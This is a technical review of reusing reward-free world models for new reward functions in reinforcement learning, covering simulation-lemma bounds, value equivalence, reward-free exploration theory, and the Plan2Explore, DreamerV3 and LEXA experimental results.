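# Reusing reward-free world models for new tasks and reward functions

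## What it means to reuse a world model for a new reward

A world model is a learned predictor of what an agent's actions will do. For example, if the agent is a program that steers a simulated robot from camera images, its world model takes the current image and a proposed joint movement and predicts the next image, or a compressed version of it. The agent can use these predictions to test actions before carrying them out, and carry out only those predicted to turn out well. World models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a numerical signal called the reward. The reward defines the task. A walking robot, for instance, might earn a point for every step on which it moves forward.

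Most reinforcement learning has to start from scratch when the task changes. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, treats this as the main weakness of learning purely from interaction and gives the usual argument for world models as the remedy. An agent that has already learned how its environment responds to actions can reuse that knowledge when the reward changes.

If that is right, the model can be trained without a reward. Plan2Explore, published in 2020, trains its world model entirely on exploration and receives its tasks only afterward. By contrast, MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, trains its model to predict only the rewards, values and good moves of the game at hand. Experiments are needed to determine how well either kind of model carries over to a new reward, but a little theory already shows where it can fail.

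### Changing the reward leaves the transitions alone

The standard formal description of an agent's problem is the Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′ given the current state and action, a reward r(s, a), and a discount γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's value can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at that discount.

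The reward and the transitions are defined separately. If the goal of a maze moves from one corner to another, the reward function r changes, but the walls stay where they were and a step north still leads north. Reuse depends on this separation. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) makes it explicit by defining a reward-free decision process, which has only states, actions and transitions, and to which any reward can be added later.

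In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) states the underlying assumption that the next state does not depend on the task once the action is fixed. He acknowledges that a task description can still carry information about the environment. For example, an instruction to fetch milk from the fridge reveals that there is a fridge. A larger exception is a dynamics shift, where the environment changes, say because a limb gets heavier. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that methods with a reward-free phase followed by a new reward have been tested under fixed dynamics, so those results don't show whether the methods work when the environment changes.

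### How accurate the model has to be

No learned model matches the true transitions exactly, so the next thing to know is how much a given error costs. A classic result called the simulation lemma answers this. Measure the error by total variation, the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, and suppose it is at most ε for every state and action. Then for any policy, the value computed in the model differs from the true value by at most

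γε / (1−γ)²

provided that rewards lie in [0, 1] and the agent has the correct reward function. Nothing in the formula depends on which reward it is. One accurate model therefore serves every reward at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

The squared term makes the bound sensitive to small model errors. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 gives a bound of 9.9 out of a maximum of 100, which is useful. An error of 0.01, meaning only one percent of the probability is misplaced, gives a bound of 99, which guarantees almost nothing.

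Part of this pessimism comes from the proof. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out that the classic argument adds another ε of misplaced probability at each step without limit, so the total eventually exceeds 1. They instead track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1−ε of the overlap, so at least (1−ε)ᵗ remains after t steps. This gives the bound 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε)), which they show is reached exactly when the agent truly stays forever in a state with reward 1 per step, but leaves it with probability ε per step in the model.

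Agents also search for the best policy in the model and then run it in the real environment. Error can enter twice here, because the model may underestimate the value of the policy that is best in the real environment and overestimate the value of the one the agent picks. Lobel and Parr's guarantee for planning is therefore twice the bound for evaluating a fixed policy.

| Next-state error ε (γ = 0.99) | Classic bound on value error | Tight bound on value error | Guaranteed limit on loss from planning in the model |
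|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |

So the better mathematics helps less than it seems to. For an agent that plans, the bound for a one percent model error still does not rule out losing 99.5 of the 100 points. Errors in the reward do much less damage. If the agent has to learn the new reward function and gets it wrong by at most 0.01 everywhere, the classic formula adds only 0.01/(1−γ), or one point, to the possible loss. In this worst-case analysis, fitting a new reward predictor on top of a good model is the easy part of transfer.

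These are worst cases over every state and action, and nobody can certify such an ε for a neural network that works from images. Rigter and colleagues give a bound closer to practice, which counts only the average error over the states that two policies visit in the model: the policy that is truly best for the new reward and the policy that looks best in the model. Errors in states that neither policy visits don't affect the bound. Since nobody knows during exploration where those policies will lead, Rigter and colleagues replace both with a single exploration policy directed at the model's largest errors. The guarantee again holds for all rewards, with a looser constant.

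### Training on observations and training on rewards

The bounds above assume that the state is given. In practice the agent sees images, and an encoder network compresses them into latent states, the internal descriptions that the model works on. The training target largely determines what information the encoder discards.

In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) sort the many methods by what the latent state must be sufficient to predict. The most demanding target is the next observation. A weaker one is the model's own next latent state together with the reward, and the weakest is the value of each action under the best policy. They show that a latent state sufficient for a stronger target is also sufficient for the weaker ones, but the converse may not hold. If the model has to predict only its own next latent state, an encoder that maps every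 image to the same constant makes the prediction perfect but is useless. The model must therefore also predict something else, such as reward, value or observations.

*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) describes the latent states of MuZero and TD-MPC, a related planning agent, as fully dependent on the training reward. It describes those of Dreamer, a family of agents that learn behaviour from imagined trajectories, as partly dependent on it. In this classification, MuZero has to predict rewards and values accurately but does not have to predict its next latent state. TD-MPC has to predict its next latent state as well, and Dreamer also reconstructs its observations.

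There is a good argument for training on rewards and values anyway. A model of limited size that tries to predict every pixel may spend its capacity on wallpaper. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this thought into a definition. It rests on the Bellman operator, a single step of the calculation by which an agent works out values. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state,

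Tπ v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

where π supplies the action and the transition probabilities supply s′. Repeating this step from any starting v converges on the value of π. A model has its own predicted rewards and transitions and therefore its own operator, written T̃π. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T̃π v = Tπ v for every π in Π and every v in V.

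A value-equivalent model may be wrong about anything that does not affect the Bellman updates it must match. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model fitted in the usual way, by maximizing the probability of the observed transitions, can fail to be value-equivalent even when another model of the same size would be exactly so.

The larger the two sets are, the less the model may get wrong, because each added policy or function is another constraint it must satisfy. For example, with ten states, four actions and known rewards, a transition model has 360 free numbers. Matching the environment for four suitably independent policies on five independent functions leaves at most 200 of them free, by a bound in the same paper. With ten functions instead of five, none remain free, and the only value-equivalent model is the true one, which works for any reward.

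Training a decision-focused model on many policies does not necessarily make it reusable if all the training uses one reward. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) defines a looser property that is closer to what such agents need. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies Π if every policy in Π has the same value in the model as in the environment. Many different models can satisfy this, even when Π contains every possible policy. The paper proves that any of those models is good enough to find an optimal policy, and that state features with no influence on value may follow arbitrary dynamics in the model. Both results are relative to the reward that defined the values. The freedom to ignore some features helps an agent with only one task, but a second task may depend on those features.

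### Missing information

Suppose an agent at a junction can go left to end state L, go right to end state R, or stay put and receive no reward. Reward function A gives 1 for reaching either end state. L and R have the same value under every policy, so a decision-focused model may merge them into a single latent state. The merged model predicts every value correctly, and an agent that plans with it behaves optimally.

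Reward B is 1 at R and 0 at L. If the old experience contains equally many trips in each direction, the merged state has reward 1 half the time, so a new reward predictor learns to output 0.5. Left and right then look equally good, and the agent can only guess. It averages 0.5, while an agent with separate states would get 1. Neither longer planning nor more data passed through the same encoder helps.

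A model that is value-equivalent under A can also swap L and R, so that going left leads to R, and still produce correct values for A. This is worse than merging them, because an agent that plans for B with the swapped model goes left every time and scores zero. Training on B as well would rule out both the swapped and merged models, because B's value functions differ between L and R.

In this kind of failure, the latent state lacks information that the new reward depends on. Merging is permitted here but not forced, so how often it happens is an empirical question. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested this in a synthetic environment where four slowly changing quantities made up the task state and a conspicuous distractor filled much of the image. She trained a Dreamer-style model and measured how well a linear readout could recover the four quantities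 from the latent state. The readout explained about 10% of their variance when the extra training target was a single value, and 76.5% when the target was all four quantities. Those two runs also differed in how the model encoded the target, so a separate sweep within one design is stronger evidence. In that sweep, the number of quantities in the latent state matched the number of independent targets, from one to four. Giving a single target more weight in training did not add a second quantity.

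In a control environment from the same experiments, every observation showed the four quantities. Reconstructing the observations stored all of them, and a model with a single value target lost none. Reward-trained models that also reconstruct images may therefore transfer better than the junction example suggests. But predicting observations does not guarantee that a model stores what a later task needs. In another environment, a hidden coefficient governed how one signal evolved, and tracking it would have improved the prediction loss by only about 0.3%. The readouts could not recover it from any of five models trained on prediction alone. Vakalis calls this part exploratory, and it concerns one artificial environment, but the mechanism is plausible well beyond it, because a later reward can depend entirely on a small, faint or slow detail that hardly affects prediction.

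### Missing coverage

Missing coverage can make reuse fail even when the encoder is adequate. Suppose the junction also has a closed door with a room behind it, and a third reward is given only for entering the room. The model predicts observations, and its encoder would represent the room perfectly well. But if the agent never opened the door while exploring, the room is absent from the data. Every stored step then earns zero under the new reward, so the reward predictor learns to output zero everywhere, and every plan has a predicted reward of zero.

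The two failures can produce the same score, with the agent doing about as well as chance, but they need different repairs. New data from behind the door fixes missing coverage, but it doesn't help with merged states unless the encoder also changes. Rigter and colleagues' analysis also treats the two separately. Their bound assumes that the latent state preserves what is needed to predict the reward of any policy, and missing information violates that assumption. Missing coverage appears within the bound as a large model error along the route that the new task requires.

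*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) shows how to rule out missing coverage in environments with a finite number of states. Some states are so hard to reach that no policy gets there with more than a tiny probability, and these can be ignored because they contribute almost nothing to the value of any policy. The rest are "significant", and the data must include all of them. For each state and time step, the algorithm sets an artificial reward of 1 for being there and uses an existing method to learn policies that reach it. It then collects data by running the learned policies at random. From that dataset, an agent can compute near-optimal policies for any number of rewards with no further exploration.

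Reward-free exploration needs more data than learning for one known reward by a factor of S, the number of states. A matching lower bound shows that some such factor is unavoidable. With 1,000 states, that is very roughly a thousand times the data, so full coverage is worthwhile mainly when the model will be reused for many rewards. This factor also explains why experiments on camera images, which have too many states to count, use heuristics for exploration and cannot offer a comparable guarantee.

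### How researchers test transfer

Experiments differ most in what the agent may do after it is told the new task. The strictest protocol is zero-shot transfer, in which the agent has no further contact with the environment. Jin and colleagues' planning phase fits this protocol exactly, because the agent has only a dataset and a reward function. With a world model, researchers usually relabel the stored experience. They compute the new reward for each step, fit a reward predictor to those labels, and let the agent plan or train a new policy inside the model. Although this requires no new interaction, it does require new information, because someone must be able to work out the reward for old data. That is trivial in a simulator that exposes object positions, but may take human labelling if there are only images.

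Tamassia and colleagues avoid relabelling by predicting rewards only from a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates. A new goal then needs only a new formula over those properties. But the user must choose the properties in advance, the model generally needs labels for them during training, and the method cannot handle rewards that depend on anything else.

Few-shot transfer allows a small, specified amount of interaction after the task is given. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* describes one such method, VISR, which learns features and skills without reward, then uses brief exposure to a new reward to infer how that reward weights the features. A few episodes can show what the new task rewards. They can also fill a gap in the model's coverage if they happen to reach the missing states and the model keeps learning from them.

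Fine-tuning continues training on the new task, for the whole agent or for some of its parts. If the encoder is one of those parts, it can learn to distinguish states it had previously merged. Fine-tuned scores are harder to interpret as evidence about the original model, because an agent that started from random weights would reach the same scores with enough training. Comparing the two agents is most informative early in training, after the same number of steps.

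Raw scores mean little across tasks, so it helps to put them on a common scale. The natural yardstick is a reference agent, one that had the task's reward from the start. The share of the gap closed is

(transfer score − baseline score) / (reference agent's score − baseline score).

A value of zero means the agent does no better than the baseline, and one means it matches the reference agent. Values can fall outside that range. They depend on the baseline, so it needs to be named every time. Suppose an agent scores 700 after transfer and the reference agent scores 850. The agent has closed 80% of the gap if the baseline is a random policy that scores 100, but only 67% if the baseline is a simpler exploration method that scores 400. The value also depends on the reference agent's training budget, since a reference agent that stopped learning early is easy to match.

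## Plan2Explore: exploring without reward, then solving 20 control tasks

An agent that explores without a reward needs some other signal to guide it, or it may never open the closed door in the junction example. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) took that signal from the world model. Their agent, Plan2Explore, seeks out situations in which the model's predictions of what will happen next are uncertain, trains the model on what it finds there, and repeats.

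### The exploration reward

Plan2Explore's world model uses an encoder network to turn each camera image into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. A recurrent network combines the embedding with the previous latent state and action to produce the current latent state. A transition predictor learns to predict the same latent state from only the previous latent state and action, which lets the agent predict many steps ahead without new images. Training a decoder to reconstruct the image from the latent state helps the latent state retain what is visible.

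Alongside this model, the agent trains five small networks. Each takes a latent state and an action and predicts the embedding of the next image. The five start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so they disagree about unfamiliar situations and agree about familiar ones. The exploration reward for taking action a in latent state s is the variance of their predictions:

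D(s, a) = 1/(K−1) · Σₖ (μₖ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a))²

Here K is 5, μₖ is the prediction of network k, and μ̄ is the average prediction.

An older method, curiosity, rewards the agent for prediction error instead. The two differ when the environment is noisy. Suppose one number in the next embedding is 0 or 1 depending on a coin flip. The best prediction is 0.5, and with enough data all five networks will predict it. The squared error stays at 0.25 however much the agent learns, so a curious agent keeps getting rewarded for watching the coin. Plan2Explore stops rewarding the agent for this because the variance among the five predictions falls to zero.

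Sekar and colleagues derive this reward from a principle in experimental design: choose the experiment that should teach you the most about the unknown parameters. Let w be the parameters of the best predictor and h′ the next embedding. The expected information from trying action a in state s is

I(h′; w | s, a) = H(h′ | s, a) − H(h′ | w, s, a),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next embedding. The term subtracted from it is the noise that would remain even if w were known, so the difference is what the agent can still learn. Sekar and colleagues treat the five networks as equally likely candidates for w and give each prediction the same fixed spread. The noise term is then constant, and the information grows as the five predictions move apart. The total uncertainty has no convenient formula, so they use the variance in its place.

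This approximation is fairly loose. Five candidates can supply at most ln 5 (about 1.6) units of information, but their variance has no upper limit. The agent may therefore seek out very large disagreements that yield little more information than moderate ones.

### Planning in imagination

The formula for D needs only a predicted latent state and an action, so the agent can calculate D for situations it has never visited and train its exploration policy entirely inside the model. This technique, called latent imagination, comes from the original Dreamer agent in *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019).

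Dreamer starts from latent states in its stored experience. The policy chooses actions and the transition predictor supplies the resulting latent states, for 15 steps, without generating any images. A value network estimates the rewards that would follow later. The estimated return after k imagined steps is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ v(sₖ),

where v is the value network. Dreamer uses a weighted average of these estimates for different k. Because every part of the calculation is a neural network, the agent can work out how a small change in each imagined action would alter the return, and it adjusts the policy accordingly. It keeps the world model fixed while doing this.

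Plan2Explore uses D in place of r. It repeatedly trains the world model and the five networks on the data it has collected, trains the exploration policy in imagination, and runs that policy in the real environment to collect more data.

Plan2Explore scores much higher when it plans several steps ahead. On eight of their tasks, Sekar and colleagues also tested a version that plans only one step ahead. After exploration, this version averaged 227, barely above the 218 of a model trained on random movements, while the full version averaged 637.

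### Giving the agent a task

After exploration, Plan2Explore relabels its stored data with the new reward and fits a reward predictor on the latent states. It then trains a new policy and a new value network in imagination to maximize the predicted task reward. In the zero-shot test, adaptation ends there. In the few-shot test, the agent also runs the new policy, adds those episodes to its data and continues training.

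The labels come from the simulator, which knows the robot's exact speed, while the agent sees only images.

### Zero-shot results

The 20 tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robots. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so the maximum score is 1,000. Plan2Explore explored for 3.5 million steps, or 3,500 episodes. The reference agent, Dreamer, received the task's reward throughout and ran for the same number of steps. The random-data baseline used the same model and adaptation procedure as Plan2Explore, but its data came from random actions. Sekar and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds.

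| Task | Plan2Explore | Random data | Dreamer with reward | Plan2Explore as share of Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger spin | 655.40 | 676.50 | 333.73 | 196% |
| Hopper hop | 432.58 | 12.11 | 336.57 | 129% |
| Cup catch | 962.81 | 660.35 | 963.40 | 100% |
| Pendulum swingup | 792.71 | 16.96 | 829.21 | 96% |
| Walker walk | 911.04 | 766.41 | 965.51 | 94% |
| Cheetah run | 784.45 | 0.78 | 888.84 | 88% |
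| Finger turn easy | 401.64 | 495.21 | 551.31 | 73% |
| Finger turn hard | 270.83 | 464.01 | 435.56 | 62% |
| Walker stand | 331.20 | 301.65 | 655.80 | 51% |
| Quadruped walk | 182.87 | 129.73 | 921.25 | 20% |
| Reacher hard | 66.76 | 4.10 | 438.34 | 15% |
| **Average of all 20 tasks** | **563.58** | **342.11** | **694.77** | **81%** |

According to the abstract, Plan2Explore "almost matches" an agent with access to rewards. On average, it reaches 81% of Dreamer's score. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit of its exploration, because a model trained on random movements already reaches 49%. Plan2Explore closes 63% of the gap between that model and Dreamer.

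Results also vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Plan2Explore beats Dreamer or comes within 10% of its score on nine of the 20 tasks, but scores less than two thirds as much on six others. It beats Dreamer on two tasks, hopper hop and finger spin. The hopper hop result is more impressive because random data is nearly useless there. The finger spin result mostly reflects Dreamer's poor performance on that task. Hafner and colleagues list a score of 985.70 there for D4PG, an agent without a world model, though it trained for 100 million steps.

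Random data did better than Plan2Explore on all three finger tasks and, by a small margin, on cartpole balance. In the finger tasks, a simple robot finger can spin a hinged object. Random movements probably hit the object often enough to collect the data these tasks need, while Plan2Explore may spend its time on novel states that the tasks don't require.

Ensemble disagreement also has less of an advantage over curiosity than one would expect from the theory. Sekar and colleagues built a version of curiosity that also plans in imagination, and it beat Plan2Explore on eight tasks, including quadruped walk (368.45 against 182.87), although Plan2Explore had the higher average score (563.58 against 489.26). The control suite's physics has very little randomness, so the coin-flip problem hardly arises there.

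The transfer score measures the whole procedure, not just the world model, so a low score does not always mean that the model is deficient. The walker scores 911 at walking but only 331 at standing, with the same body and physics. In the control suite, the reward for walking is the reward for standing multiplied by a speed-dependent factor of at most 1, so a policy that earns 911 for walking would earn at least 911 for standing. Exploration used no information about either task, so it is unlikely to have produced a much worse model for standing. The reward predictor or the policy training is a more plausible cause, especially since Dreamer, which trains with reward, shows the same pattern (965.51 for walking and 655.80 for standing).

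The reference agent may be too easy to match as well. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer averages 823.39 on the same 20 tasks after 5 million steps. It scores 817.05 on reacher hard and 888.39 on quadruped run in their results, but only 438.34 and 373.25 in the Plan2Explore comparison. Plan2Explore closes only 46% of the gap between random data and Dreamer's higher average. The comparison isn't fair because Dreamer had 43% more steps, but it shows how much the result depends on when the reference agent stops training.

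### Few-shot results

For the few-shot test, Sekar and colleagues chose eight tasks that posed different difficulties, such as sparse rewards, unstable balance and long planning. Plan2Explore explored for 1 million steps without reward, then collected 150,000 steps with it. It averaged 643.73, while Dreamer averaged 700.27 after 1.15 million steps, all with the reward. Plan2Explore thus reached 92% of Dreamer's score and closed 90% of the gap between Dreamer and an agent that started from random data and adapted in the same way. On hopper hop, Plan2Explore again scored higher than Dreamer, 307.16 to 163.32.

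Most of the improvement from 81% to 92% comes from the choice of tasks rather than the extra practice. On the same eight tasks, Plan2Explore had already reached 91% of Dreamer's score in the zero-shot test. The other 12 tasks, which include both quadruped tasks and reacher hard, lowered the average. Zero-shot transfer closed 86% of the gap over random data on the selected eight tasks and 34% on the other 12.

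With the practice, Plan2Explore reached about the same average on these eight tasks in 1.15 million steps as it had in 3.5 million steps of exploration alone.

So "almost matches" fairly describes the eight selected tasks but not the full set. In their closing discussion, Sekar and colleagues more carefully describe the zero-shot results as competitive with Dreamer on some tasks.

### The cheetah experiment

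Sekar and colleagues tested whether a model from ordinary, reward-driven training would have transferred just as well. They used the cheetah, a simulated running robot that moves in a vertical plane, and wrote three new rewards for it. The reward for running backward was the backward speed divided by 10 metres per second, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The rewards for flipping forward and backward used the speed of rotation in the same way, divided by 5 radians per second.

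A Dreamer agent collected all its data while learning to run forward, then was tested zero-shot on the three new tasks. It ran forward well but performed about as badly as random exploration on the new tasks, even on running backward. Plan2Explore beat it on all three. The results appear only as learning curves, so the gap is hard to quantify exactly.

Dreamer's result is probably due to a lack of relevant data, as in the closed-door problem. A cheetah running forward has a negative backward speed, so the new reward function labels those steps zero. The model has also seen few examples of the movements needed to run backward. It is less likely that Dreamer's latent states had become specialized for running forward, because both agents reconstruct images, and a faithful reconstruction has to preserve the cheetah's posture whichever way it is moving.

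Besides being trained on different data, Dreamer's model also learned to predict the reward for running forward, which could have influenced its latent states, though probably only slightly. When Hafner and colleagues compared training targets for Dreamer, image reconstruction worked best on most tasks, and reward prediction alone was not enough to learn from. A cleaner experiment would train a new model on Dreamer's data without any reward and see whether it fails too.

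The experiment is good evidence that narrow data can ruin transfer, but it gives no evidence about decision-focused models such as MuZero, which don't have to reconstruct images.

### What theory can guarantee

Plan2Explore has no guarantee that it will find everything a later task needs. Jin and colleagues' algorithm has one, for environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. To come within ε of the best possible total reward, for every reward function at once, it needs about

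H⁵S²A / ε²

episodes of exploration. This leaves out logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. They also prove that no algorithm can offer the same guarantee with fewer than about H²S²A/ε² episodes.

Intuitively, the S² arises because a later reward may assign any values to the S possible next states. The agent must therefore learn the full distribution over them, which takes a number of samples proportional to S, and it must do so for each action in up to S different states. An agent with one known reward only has to learn how good the next state is on average, which takes far fewer samples.

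With 1,000 states, ten actions, ten-step episodes and a permitted loss of 0.1 points out of ten, the lower limit is 100 billion episodes, ignoring constants. Plan2Explore explored for only 3,500. It can succeed with so few because its environments are far from the worst case. A robot's movements are smooth, so experience of one posture helps predict what will happen in similar ones.

*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) improved on Jin and colleagues' bound with a simpler algorithm, and other researchers reduced the dependence on episode length, but the bounds still grew with S². Much of this data is needed because it must serve every conceivable reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm for the easier problem of N reward functions, where the data required grows with S·log N. For 20 tasks, the natural logarithm of N is about 3.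 Reusing a model for a modest list of tasks may therefore require much less data than preparing it for every possible reward.

Jin and colleagues' algorithm does not work on camera images because it has to count how often each action leads from one state to another. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the agent will almost never see the same image twice and cannot build up useful counts. It must generalize between similar images, and any guarantee then depends on the features it uses to compare them.

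*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) analyzes two such cases. If the agent has d given features, and both the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear functions of them, then about d³H⁶/ε² episodes suffice, however many states there are. The algorithm resembles Plan2Explore in that the agent's only reward during exploration is its own uncertainty.

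If the features can express only the values of the best policy as a linear function, any reward-free algorithm may need exponentially many episodes, even in an environment without randomness. With a known reward, a polynomial number is enough in the same kind of environment. In the worst case, then, efficient reward-free exploration requires features that describe the transitions, not just the values.

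Plan2Explore tries to learn such features, but it must do so from data it is still collecting. If its encoder misses something, the five networks will not disagree about it, and the agent will have no reason to explore it. Wang and colleagues' guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that the right features are available from the start. Both Plan2Explore and the theory also need a separate exploration phase before the reward arrives. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* points to this condition, which an agent that must earn rewards from its first day cannot meet.

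### Later tests with newer versions of Dreamer

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) applied the Plan2Explore recipe to DreamerV3, a much stronger successor of the original Dreamer. It compared 24 exploration rewards, including ensemble disagreement, and prevented task rewards from changing the world model during exploration. On 25 control suite tasks, after only 1 million exploration steps, many of the 24 rewards led to performance matching that of an agent trained with the task's reward, and disagreement was among the best.

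Easier observations and a better Dreamer are the likely reasons for this large improvement over 81%. The agents received the robots' joint states instead of images, so they did not have to work out body positions from pixels. The summary score is an interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the tasks before averaging, so an agent could fail on about six tasks without lowering it. This choice of average explains little of the improvement, though, because the same calculation on the 2020 results gives 83%.

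Results from images were more mixed. In Craftax Classic, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and crafts tools, the best exploration method used a simple prediction-error reward rather than disagreement, and it reached 51% of the reference score after 5 million steps. Keller and colleagues attribute the low score more to the game's structure than to the images, because zero-shot transfer from images worked well for the walker robot. To make a stone pickaxe, for example, a player must first complete a chain of other steps. An agent that never completes the early steps while exploring collects no data about the later ones.

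A little training with the reward helped a great deal in this game. The best method was Never Give Up, which rewards situations that are new both within an episode and over the agent's whole history. After 500,000 steps with the task's reward, its agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one trained from scratch. The agent trained from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score. However, Never Give Up had first explored for 5 million steps, more than it saved on a single task. If each task brought a similar saving, exploration would reduce the total number of steps from the second task onward.

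Keller and colleagues also ran a more recent experiment similar to the cheetah one. Their baseline agent collected data while learning to make a walker robot stand, and the others explored the same environment without a reward. All the agents then had to learn to walk and run inside their models. Curiosity-type exploration improved most on the baseline. As with the cheetah, the baseline differed in both its training signal and its data, so the result confirms that exploration helps in practice but doesn't fully separate the effects of the two.

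Exploration remained uneven in a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. After 1 million steps, one method opened the microwave every time. None of the 24 methods opened the hinged cabinet, and only one succeeded with the bottom burner, 20% of the time.

Not every later "zero-shot" result tests a new reward. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses DreamerV3 and ensemble disagreement for simulated driving, but its zero-shot test runs the unchanged exploration policy in unfamiliar towns. This measures how well the exploration behaviour works in new places, not how well the model can be reused for a new goal.

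*SENSEI* (2025) reports a less favourable result for Plan2Explore in MiniHack, a set of small dungeon puzzles. DreamerV3 agents that started from a world model trained during 500,000 steps of Plan2Explore exploration did not consistently learn new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch. SENSEI is a rival method, so its developers had an interest in this comparison. It uses a large pre-trained model to steer exploration toward situations that seem meaningful. Its agents opened a locked chest more often while exploring, and world models trained on their data gave clear improvements on the later tasks, which suggests that Plan2Explore had collected too little data of this kind.

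## Latent Explorer Achiever: tasks given as goal images

With Plan2Explore, someone still has to write a reward function for each new task and compute it for stored experience. If the task is to move a kettle, it may be easier to show the robot a picture of the kettle in its new place. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced Latent Explorer Achiever (LEXA), an agent that takes its tasks as goal images. LEXA explores without a reward and practises reaching images from its own past experience. A user then gives it a goal image, which it tries to match with no further training.

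### One model and two policies

LEXA learns a Dreamer-style world model from camera images and trains two policies on rollouts generated by the model. The explorer maximizes ensemble disagreement, much as in Plan2Explore. The achiever takes the current latent state and the embedding of a goal image, and chooses actions that should bring the state closer to the goal.

During training, the goal images come from the agent's stored experience, so no human has to supply them. The achiever imagines a trajectory toward each goal and receives a reward for closeness to it. Its value network also takes the goal as input.

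In the real environment, LEXA alternates between exploration episodes and practice episodes, in which the achiever tries to reach a randomly chosen stored image. The practice episodes produce data along the achiever's routes, which helps correct the model's errors there.

Earlier goal-reaching agents often reused data by relabelling it with a different goal. If an agent failed to reach one image, it could still learn from the attempt by treating an image it did reach as the goal. LEXA instead trains its world model on all its data, then uses the model to simulate as many new attempts at each goal as it needs.

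### Two measures of closeness

Mendonca and colleagues tried two ways of measuring how close the agent is to its goal. The simpler one is the cosine similarity between the current latent state s and the latent state g inferred from the goal image:

r(s, g) = Σᵢ sᵢgᵢ / (‖s‖ ‖g‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. It works badly when the task depends on a small object. Suppose a latent state consists of ten numbers, each 1 or −1, with nine describing the robot arm and one describing the kettle. If the arm matches the goal image and the kettle doesn't, the similarity is 0.8. If the kettle matches but three of the arm's numbers are wrong, the similarity is 0.4. The achiever therefore learns to copy the arm's position and ignore the kettle.

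The other measure is an estimate of how many steps it takes to get from one image to another. LEXA trains a network d on pairs of states from the achiever's imagined trajectories:

d(êₜ, êₜ₊ₖ) ≈ k/H, with reward r = −d(êₜ, e_g)

Here êₜ is the model's prediction of the image embedding at step t, e_g is the embedding of the goal image, and H is the length of an imagined trajectory. Suppose H is 15, and the arm needs 3 steps to get into position but 12 to move the kettle. The penalty is now 0.2 for a misplaced arm and 0.8 for a misplaced kettle, so the achiever gains more reward by moving the kettle than by positioning the arm.

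Two states in the same imagined trajectory are never more than H steps apart, so a network trained only on such pairs would give poor estimates for distant images. To prevent this, LEXA takes a tenth of the training pairs from different trajectories and labels them with the maximum distance.

The step count describes how long the current achiever takes, which may be much longer than the shortest route would take. It should become more accurate as the achiever improves. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) similarly notes that its measure of closeness reflects the exploring agent's behaviour, whereas some other methods estimate the best possible route.

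Cosine similarity works better for body poses. The robot controls almost everything that changes in the image, so visual similarity is a good guide, while the step-count network has to learn its measure from scratch. The step count may also do worse because it gives little weight to anything the robot can change quickly. That helps when the arm is a distraction, but not when the whole task is to position a limb.

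### Results on the goal-image benchmark

The benchmark has four environments. In two of them, a simulated walker and a quadruped must reach poses such as lying down or balancing, with 12 goal images for each robot. RoboBins has eight goals for a robot arm with two blocks and two bins. RoboKitchen has 12 goals involving a kettle, a microwave, a burner, a light switch and two cabinets. The total is 44 goals, although the paper's abstract gives the number as 40.

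An attempt succeeds only if every object is in the right place at the end. In the kitchen, an arm that moves the kettle correctly but knocks a cabinet open has failed. Mendonca and colleagues trained each agent with three random seeds and reported the following success rates, in percent:

| Agent | Walker poses | Quadruped poses | RoboBins | RoboKitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA, step count | 36.7 | 31.4 | 69.4 | 37.5 |
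| LEXA, cosine similarity | 73.1 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 6.0 |
| DDL | 40.0 | 22.5 | 35.4 | 0.0 |
| DIAYN | 0.3 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 |
| GCSL | 1.1 | 15.8 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Skew-Fit | 0.0 | 5.5 | 15.8 | 0.2 |

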